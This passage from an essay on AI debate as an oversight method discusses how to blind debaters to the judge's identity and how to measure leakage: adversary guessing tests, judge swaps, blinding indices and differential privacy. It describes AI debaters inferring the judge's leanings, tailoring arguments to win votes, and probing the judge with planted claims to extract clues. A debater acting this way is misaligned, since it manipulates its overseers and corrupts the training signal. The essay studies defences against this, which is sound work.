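Giving the judge a new identifier in each debate stops debaters from compiling a judge's record only if designers also clear the debaters' memory between debates and the judge's writing style doesn't identify the judge. With a pool of 18 judges, a debater that could recognize each one would have about 16 verdicts per judge after 288 debates, and a training run may include many thousands of debates.

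Bringing in new judges limits how long any one record can grow, even if debaters do recognize them. It can also improve the training data. Barreto and colleagues derived a limit on how far a preference model's error on its training data can differ from its error on the whole population. The main part of that limit grows with

√[(W/n + B)/m]

Here *m* is the number of judges and *n* is the number of verdicts from each. *W* measures how much the model's error varies between verdicts by the same judge, and *B* measures how much its average error varies between judges. With 1,000 verdicts from 1,000 judges, the expression under the root is W/1,000 + B/1,000. With 1,000 verdicts from 50 judges, it is W/1,000 + B/50, so the part due to differences between judges is 20 times larger. The limit is lowest when every verdict comes from a new judge, which also leaves debaters no past verdicts from that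 judge to exploit.

Recruiting and training 1,000 judges costs far more than 50, and Barreto and colleagues accept that so many raters may not be feasible. A cheaper compromise is to rotate judges from a moderately sized pool and retire each one after a fixed number of debates. The arithmetic above suggests that this limit should be well below 16 if the judges' types differ as much as A and B do. Rotation won't hide judge types from a debater in training, though, because a new type A judge will reward the same arguments as the last one.

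Breaking the link between verdicts and judges for everyone, including the designers, would create another problem. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved that when people belong to different types, their average values can't be worked out from anonymous choices alone. They illustrate this with three equally common types of reader, who value summaries of different lengths as follows.

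| Summary | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average value. But if readers choose between pairs of summaries, medium ones win slightly more than half the time, because each choice records which summary a reader preferred but not how strongly. A system trained on the pooled choices would write medium summaries, which nobody likes much.

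Linked choices help because they show which preferences go together in the same person. Shirali and colleagues found that pairing each choice with just one other by the same person allows a partial correction. For debate, this matters most on questions of taste or value, because on questions with a right answer, designers care more about whether verdicts are correct than about how strongly judges feel. In either case, designers can use the links in their calculations without showing them to the debaters.

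### What to release, and when

The results of Li and colleagues suggest that a verdict reveals least about the judge when it names only the winner. Separate marks for evidence, clarity and honesty, or marks on a fine scale, would show a pattern that may be characteristic of the judge. When the researchers reduced HelpSteer3's degrees of preference to a choice between two answers, the detector's F1 score fell from 72.9% to 57.7%.

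Simple win-or-lose verdicts slow training because a debater that loses doesn't learn whether its evidence was weak or its explanation unclear. They also don't show whether a win was narrow or overwhelming. Some of this detail could be recovered by collecting detailed marks from every judge, keeping them private, and using them to train a single model that scores debates for the whole pool. Debaters could then receive detailed feedback that reflects the pool's average standards rather than one judge's habits, though they would still learn what the pool likes.

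Delaying the release of verdicts helps if the delay lasts until the judge has left the pool. The debater then can't use the verdicts against that judge, although it can still learn how that type of judge tends to vote. In training, designers could collect verdicts from one group of judges, update the debater's weights, and draw a new group for the next round. Each update would have to wait for the group to finish, which could take days with human judges.

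Averages can also hide individual verdicts, but only if debaters can't calculate the verdicts from them. If a platform's running total for the side in favour of regulation changes from 55 wins in 100 debates to 56 in 101, anyone can see how the latest judge voted. The platform can prevent this by publishing a new figure only after every 100 debates, with no overlap between batches. This gives less protection if one judge decided the whole batch, or if all the judges in it were of the same type.

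Averaging rewards across debates slows learning but doesn't stop the debater from eventually learning to tailor its case to the judge. If ten separate debates all earn their average result as the reward, a winning argument in one of them changes that reward by only a tenth as much as before, and the other nine results add noise. The debater would need roughly ten times as many debates to learn the same thing, compared with 2.8 times when 20% of verdicts are flipped. Averaging several judges' verdicts on the same debate is much better for training, because it makes the reward less noisy while hiding how each judge voted.

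## Measuring what remains, and whether blinding can be complete

Each measure described so far weakens one channel, but a debater reads all the channels together. Designers therefore have to test the debater's whole input to learn what it can still infer.

### Guessing the judge

For the test, the designers record exactly what the debaters received in each debate: the question, the judge's rewritten messages, the debate number, the number of rounds and any other input. They know each judge's type from a survey. They ask a test adversary to guess the type from the record alone, and compare its accuracy with the base rate. The adversary should read all of the judge's messages from a debate together, because real attackers combine texts, as Ma and colleagues point out.

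Then they repeat the test with an adversary adapted to the blinding. They choose a blinding method, apply it to all the records, train a new adversary on some judges' blinded records, and test it on other judges' blinded records. No judge must be in both groups, or the adversary could score well by recognizing individuals. The adapted adversary's score matters more, because a debater in training also adapts to blinded messages.

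The test also needs an adversary that the rewriter wasn't tuned against, because the rewriter could learn to defeat one adversary without removing the information. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) found this problem with text classifiers in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained the classifiers against an adversary that tried to recover the writer's demographic traits from the classifiers' internal representations of the text. The adversary's accuracy fell to chance during training, but a new classifier trained afterwards on the same representations recovered the traits much more often than chance.

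Checking that the platform has deleted certain details cannot replace this test. In *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a masking program on 144 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. It hid 99.7% of the direct identifiers, such as names, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still infer about two-thirds of the personal information in the originals, including people's ages, nationalities and occupations. A debate judge's short question would give away much less than a long, detailed court judgment, but a checklist of deleted fields would not show how much can still be inferred from either.

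Small tests can miss real leaks. If 60% of judges lean left, an adversary can be right 60% of the time by always guessing "left." If its true accuracy is 65%, designers need about 740 unseen judges for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The debate experiments by Michael's and Rahman's teams had 19 and 68 human judges. Forty messages from one judge can't replace forty judges, because the messages all reflect the same person's habits. AI judges with written personas are cheaper, but they may behave more stereotypically than people and make the leak look larger than it is.

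### Scoring the guesses

Even in a large test, measuring only accuracy can miss a leak. Suppose 600 judges lean left and 400 lean right, and an adversary guesses "left" for 420 of the first group and 220 of the second. It is right about 420 + 180 = 600 of the 1,000 judges, which is the base rate it would match by always guessing "left". But it guesses "left" for 70% of the left-leaning judges and only 55% of the right-leaning ones, so the records do contain information about which way the judges lean.

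Medical researchers have a similar problem. In a blinded clinical trial, patients don't know whether they are receiving the treatment or a placebo, and researchers sometimes ask them to guess. A blinding index turns the guesses into a number. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) compares three of these indices.

The James index, from 1996, gives one figure for the whole trial:

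J = [1 + d + (1 − d) × (O − E)/E] / 2

Here *d* is the share of people who answer "don't know". *O* is the share of wrong guesses among everyone else, counted at half weight, and *E* is what *O* would be if guesses were unrelated to the treatment. The index is 0 when everyone guesses correctly, 0.5 when everyone guesses at random, and 1 when everyone answers "don't know".

The Bang index, from 2004, is the share of correct guesses minus the share of wrong ones, calculated separately for each group. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the two shares are equal.

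*Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* (Lensen, Afroz and colleagues, 2026) reports both the Bang and James indices for two trials in which 139 women received a procedure meant to help them conceive and another 139 received a sham version. In the treated group, 89 guessed correctly, 18 guessed wrongly and 32 didn't know, so the Bang index is (89 − 18)/139, or 0.51. In the sham group, 72 were right, 40 were wrong and 27 didn't know, which gives 0.23. The James index for the two groups combined was 0.42. By either measure, the blinding had partly failed. The women who had the real procedure also reported much more pain.

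Neither index suits judge blinding very well. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (Petroff, Bacak and colleagues, 2024) shows that the James index is 0.5 both when everyone guesses at random and when half the people know the answer and the other half say "don't know". The Bang index assumes that people with no information split their guesses evenly. In one acupuncture trial, all 42 patients who had real acupuncture and 19 of the 21 who had the sham guessed that theirs was real. The Bang index is 1 for the first group and −0.81 for the second, although the patients could barely tell the two treatments apart.

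A debater facing a 60/40 pool is in the same position as those patients. If it knows nothing about the judge, its best guess is always "left", and the Bang index would be 1 for left-leaning judges and −1 for the rest. Petroff and colleagues propose a simpler measure, the share of one group that guesses "treatment" minus the share of the other group that does. This difference is 0 for a debater that always guesses "left", and 0.70 − 0.55, or 0.15, for the adversary in the example above.

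Their index doesn't allow "don't know", because how often people choose it depends on how they are asked. At one hospital, 29% of patients gave that answer, compared with 72% at another hospital in the same trial. In *A mixed methods approach to assess the reliability of a test*, a study of 26 surgical patients, replacing "don't know" with forced guesses raised the Bang index from 0.15 to 0.38 in one group and lowered it from 0.31 to 0.08 in the other.

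Designers can ask an AI adversary for a probability, which is better than a forced guess because it also shows changes in confidence. In the earlier 60/40 example, the judge's phrase changed how sure the debater was but never changed its guess, so even the simple index would not detect the effect. Averaged over all judges, the phrase gives only about 0.009 bits of information about the judge, but many such phrases could add up.

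### The dispute over asking people to guess

Medical researchers disagree about whether to ask for guesses. In 2001, CONSORT, a widely used guideline for reporting clinical trials, recommended reporting how well blinding had worked. The *CONSORT 2010 Statement* (Schulz, Altman and Moher, 2010) dropped the recommendation, citing a lack of evidence for the practice and doubts about whether such checks are valid.

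The best-known objection comes from the trial researcher David Sackett and concerns a trial of two stroke-prevention drugs, aspirin and sulfinpyrazone. The doctors expected sulfinpyrazone to work better, so they guessed that the patients who did well were taking it. But aspirin worked better. The guesses therefore reflected the patients' health and the doctors' expectations, and couldn't show whether anyone had leaked which drug a patient was taking.

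Lensen and colleagues found a similar pattern in women who guessed at the end of the study whether they had received scratching. The trials found no evidence that scratching affected the chance of pregnancy, but 14 of the 17 women who had become pregnant guessed that they had received it, compared with 44 of the 119 who had not become pregnant.

Webster, Bishop and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the success of blinding in placebo-controlled trials*, defend asking participants which treatment they think they received. Their main example is a trial of vitamin C for colds, in which patients could taste the difference between the sour vitamin and the sweet placebo. The vitamin seemed to work, but the benefit disappeared among patients who had remained blind. Without the patients' guesses, the researchers would have wrongly concluded that the vitamin worked. Webster and colleagues also want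 researchers to ask participants why they made their guess, which can help to separate guesses based on side effects from guesses based on a visible benefit.

I think the case for asking debaters to guess the judge's identity is stronger than the case for asking patients to guess their treatment, because designers can avoid two of the problems. Asking patients can make them suspicious and lead them to work out their treatment. Designers can copy an AI debater in the middle of a debate, question the copy and delete it without disturbing the original. They can also ask before anyone knows the verdict, so the outcome can't influence the guess.

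Asking a debater to guess the judge's identity after every turn would show when the judge became recognizable. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* notes that blinding can also fade during a medical trial, for example when side effects appear. But a debater may not report everything it has inferred, and nobody has trained it to guess well, so its answers are worth collecting only in addition to those of a test adversary.

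### Swapping the judge

A correct guess shows that debaters have information about the judge's identity. To find out whether they use it, designers can change only the judge, keeping the question, sides, rules and opponent the same, and compare the speeches.

The speeches will differ anyway, because language models choose their words partly at random. Designers therefore need to run many debates, perhaps 20 with a left-leaning judge and 20 with a right-leaning one. They measure how much the two sets of speeches differ, for instance by counting how often each argument appears. Then they shuffle the 40 judge labels and measure again, a thousand times. If only ten of the shuffles produce a difference as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

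When the two judges ask about different things, good answers can look like tailoring. Designers can avoid this by giving both judges the same questions and varying only a clue to the judge's identity, such as spelling. They can also compare what debaters say on subjects that neither judge has raised, much as Timoneda did with chatbots.

The next step is to test whether the differences between the speeches win votes, by showing all the speeches to new judges of both types. Suppose left-leaning judges vote for the speeches written for left-leaning judges 60% of the time and for the others 54%, and right-leaning judges favor the speeches written for right-leaning judges by the same margin. The tailoring is then worth about six points. If both types prefer the same speeches, the debater has changed its arguments without fitting them to the judge.

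The two tests can disagree, and the table shows how to read them together.

| Adversary beats the base rate | Speeches differ by more than chance | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Clues reach the debater, and it responds to them |
| Yes | No | Clues reach the debater, but it doesn't act on them |
| No | Yes | The adversary has missed a clue |
| No | No | Any leak is too small or too subtle for these tests |

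A leak that debaters ignore may not stay harmless, because one more weak clue could make a debater sure enough to change its case.

### Why a failed guess proves little

If an adversary beats the base rate in a sound test, there is a leak. If it doesn't, a stronger adversary might.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text and asked who had written it, with no web access, writing samples or list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews from the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning, although neither the reviews nor their authors' names had been public. It could do this because it had seen other writing by the same people in training.

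More reasoning also raised Fable 5.2's accuracy on Reddit users it rated as a little familiar, from 8% at low effort to 38% at maximum effort. Testing only at low effort would have made these users seem fairly safe. For users it rated as very familiar, accuracy barely changed (88% and 89%).

People who have published little are much harder to name. Claude Opus 5.5 identified none of the 91 stories by authors it didn't know. Judges drawn from the general public are therefore a safer choice in this respect than academics or journalists. But a debater doesn't need to have read a judge's earlier writing to guess the judge's type.

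Rewriting helped only partly against these models, and it may not hide whether the judge is a person. Desai and colleagues also tested texts in which a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose, and Fable 5.2 recognized the ideas as human 99.3% of the time. Some of those texts had only light edits, and documents in the full collection averaged 751 words, so a judge's one-sentence question should be harder to classify. If the judge is an AI model, its wording can reveal which company made it. Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but was far less accurate for models from other companies.

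Designers can learn more by testing adversaries of increasing strength than by testing only one. If accuracy is still rising with the strongest model at the highest effort, a better debater would probably do even better. Designers can also give the adversary advantages that debaters lack, such as web search or all of a judge's messages from many debates. An adversary's failure is more reassuring when it has these advantages, but its measured accuracy is still subject to sampling error. If it guesses correctly for 60% of 500 judges it hasn't seen before, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 56% to 64%.

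### What zero leakage requires

No experiment can show that a leak is exactly zero, but probability theory gives the condition for it. For two types of judge, the condition is

P(m | left) = P(m | right) for every possible m

where *m* is everything about the judge that reaches the debater. In words, every type of judge must send the same messages with the same probabilities. Every likelihood ratio is then 1, and the debater's best estimate stays at the base rate, however capable it is. Silence counts as a message here, and so does ending the debate after one round.

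Petroff and colleagues use a similar standard for clinical trials. They consider blinding successful if treated and untreated patients have the same beliefs about which treatment they received, even if 90% of each group think they were treated. Because this standard concerns beliefs, a trial could meet it when patients have overlooked a clue. The condition on messages is stricter because it rules out any such clue.

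Rewriting can't add information about the judge, as long as the rewriter sees only the judge's message and treats every judge alike. Anyone who could guess the judge from the rewritten version could make the same guess from the original by running the rewriter themselves. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. It doesn't apply if the rewriter also has the judge's profile, because details from the profile could then appear in the text.

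Removing all the information is much harder. Suppose 30% of left-leaning judges ask how a policy affects poor households and 70% ask about its cost, while for right-leaning judges the split is 20% to 80%. A rewriter that preserves each question also preserves these percentages, which is why heavy rewriting left the content information in Wang and Luo's reviews almost untouched. Replacing every question with "please say more" would remove the difference, but the judge could no longer ask anything specific.

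A platform that knows each judge's type could take the less drastic step of replacing a third of the left-leaning judges' questions about poor households with questions about cost. For both types, 20% of questions would then be about poor households and 80% about cost, so the leak would be zero. But one left-leaning judge in ten would get an answer to a question they hadn't asked. The calculation is easy with only two possible questions. Real questions vary far more, and designers would need to know how often each type asks each one.

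Even good rewriting involves a trade-off between privacy and meaning. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps the personal clues a message needs for its purpose and removes the rest. On one collection of Reddit-style posts, it cut the share of traits that an AI adversary guessed correctly from 65.0% to 35.3%. The share fell from 59.3% to 9.8% for location but didn't fall for income. On a second collection, the adversary guessed 41.0% of traits correctly, compared with 33.4% for a method that removed clues more aggressively. However, the more aggressive method scored much lower on a combined measure of readability, accuracy and closeness to the original text (0.721, compared with 0.923).

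### Capping the leak instead

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits a leak without requiring it to be zero. Meisenbacher, Kleinert and Matthes (2026), in *A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution*, set out the version that applies to text. A program that adds randomness to messages satisfies it if, for any two original messages x and x′ and any output z,

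P(z | x) ≤ e^ε × P(z | x′)

Here ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and *e* is about 2.718. The formula caps the likelihood ratio, so whatever the debater sees is at most e^ε times as probable under one original message as under another. The same cap then applies to any two types of judge.

With ε at 0.5, each message can multiply the odds by at most about 1.65, so six messages can multiply them by at most 1.65⁶, or about 20. In a 60/40 pool, that could raise the debater's estimate from 60% to 97% in the worst case. Unlike a test result, this guarantee holds against any debater, including one much stronger than today's models.

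For example, suppose every left-leaning judge would answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question and every right-leaning one "no". To keep ε at 0.5, the platform can pass on the true answer about 62% of the time and the opposite answer 38% of the time. Six such answers will typically about double the odds, raising the estimate from 60% to about 76%, well short of the worst case. But the debaters receive the wrong answer more than a third of the time, and an honest debater can't correct a misunderstanding if it doesn't know what the judge meant.

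Free text needs far bigger budgets. Meisenbacher and colleagues experimented with online reviews, replacing words and short phrases with randomly chosen ones close in meaning. Each replacement uses some of the budget, and the total grows over the document. Their strictest setting allowed 0.1 per word, or 5.2 for an average Trustpilot review. If that were a simple cap, one review could multiply the odds by about 180. Their loosest setting allowed 935 for a Yelp review, which is too high to rule out anything in practice. The exact factors vary because they used a relaxed form of the guarantee, in which the cap depends on how far apart the originals are in meaning.

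How a program divides the privacy budget among words matters, because it can disguise revealing words heavily and leave the others nearly intact. Meisenbacher and colleagues tried 180 combinations of settings and found none that was best for both privacy and usefulness.

A method can borrow techniques from differential privacy without having its formal guarantee. Li and colleagues took much of their method for rewriting students' posts from a differentially private one, including adding random noise when choosing between candidate rewrites. They say their method has no formal guarantee because the text it releases is one of the candidates, which were written using students' real posts as examples. Oh and colleagues tested a method based on differential privacy that paraphrases text with a lot of randomness. It protected only about 30% of the personal information on average, the lowest of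 the four methods they compared.

In debate, a privacy guarantee is most practical where messages are simple. Designers could add noise to a judge's choices from a menu of questions, or to the verdicts that debaters read, and calculate a limit on the total leak in advance. The privacy budget has to cover every message that a debater can link to the same judge. If a judge keeps one identifier for ten debates and sends six messages in each, an ε of 0.5 per message allows a debater's odds on the judge's identity to grow by a factor of up to e³⁰, about ten trillion.

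### Adding the channels together

Weak clues from several channels can combine into a fairly confident guess. Suppose 60% of judges lean left, and a debater sees three independent kinds of clue from a left-leaning judge: a choice of topic, a rewritten message and five past verdicts, which are also independent of each other. The topic has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the style that remains in the message has a ratio of 1.3. Each verdict provides 0.18 nats of evidence, about the average for a type A judge in the earlier example, so five provide 0.9 nats and multiply the odds by e^0.9, or 2.46.

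| Evidence so far | Multiply the odds by | Odds of left | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make-up of the pool | – | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| Topic | 1.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| Style after rewriting | 1.3 | 2.9 to 1 | 75% |
| Five verdicts | 2.46 | 7.2 to 1 | 88% |

No single channel looks alarming here. A designer who tested only the rewritten messages would find a ratio of 1.3 and might reasonably approve them.

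The 88% applies to a left-leaning judge whose topic and style both correctly suggest that leaning. Other judges give weaker or misleading clues. Suppose 30% of left-leaning judges choose the topic, compared with 20% of right-leaning ones, 26% show the style trait, compared with 20%, and 70% of their verdicts favour regulation, compared with 40%. Averaged over the whole pool, the debater's best guess would be right about 78% of the time. Nearly all of the improvement over guessing without these clues comes from the verdicts. The topic and style rarely change the guess, but they change how sure the debater is, and so whether tailoring is worth the risk.

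Real clues are often correlated, which usually makes them less informative together than independent clues would be. If judges who choose the topic also tend to write in the telltale style, whatever their politics, the style adds little once the debater knows the topic. If it adds nothing, the final probability falls from 88% to 85%. If the five verdicts also concern almost the same question and provide only as much evidence as one, the probability falls to 73%. A debater that wrongly treats such clues as independent will be overconfident and may tailor its case to the wrong type of judge.

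Correlation between channels can also make them reveal more together than they do separately. For example, left-leaning judges might write formally about economics and casually about sport, while right-leaning judges do the opposite. If each group writes about the two subjects equally often, neither subject nor tone alone reveals a judge's politics, but the two together reveal it with certainty. Testing each channel separately would miss this, so the test adversary has to see everything the debater sees in one input.

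### Whether blinding can be complete

Whether blinding can be complete depends on what the judge does and what the debaters get back. Each row below assumes the platform has removed names, timing and other metadata.

| Arrangement | What debaters can infer about this judge | What they can learn about the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Silent judge, drawn at random, with an assigned topic and no verdict returned | Nothing beyond the base rate | Nothing new |
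| Judge asks questions, which the platform rewrites | Some of the judge's concerns and doubts | What judges tend to ask |
| Debaters read verdicts that they can't link to a judge | Nothing beyond the base rate | How the pool votes |
| Debaters read verdicts linked to the judge | The judge's likely type, after enough verdicts | How the pool votes |
| Debaters train on verdicts | Whatever any remaining cue reveals | What persuades the pool |

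If the judge is silent, the debaters can be completely blinded to which individual is judging. They receive the same input whoever the judge is, so they can't infer the judge's identity from it, however capable they are. This requires that the choice of judge not depend on the topic and that the number of rounds be fixed, because a judge who can stop the debate is no longer silent.

Even then, debaters can tailor their arguments to the majority of judges in the pool. If a single AI model judges every debate, hiding which judge is assigned achieves nothing.

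Blinding can't be complete in practice if the judge chooses what to ask, because people's questions depend partly on their beliefs. Verdicts returned to the debaters are easier to control, since designers can withhold them or remove whatever links them to the judge.

Blinding is hardest during training. Training can't work without some signal of who won, and the debater can learn to use any cue that remains, as the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues did with favourite colours.

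A trained debater might also learn to produce new clues. It could open with a claim that left-leaning judges usually challenge and right-leaning judges usually let pass, then choose its main argument based on the response. Debates recorded before training would not include this tactic, so an adversary tested on them would miss it. Designers therefore have to repeat both the guessing test and the judge swap during training, using the debater's latest debates.
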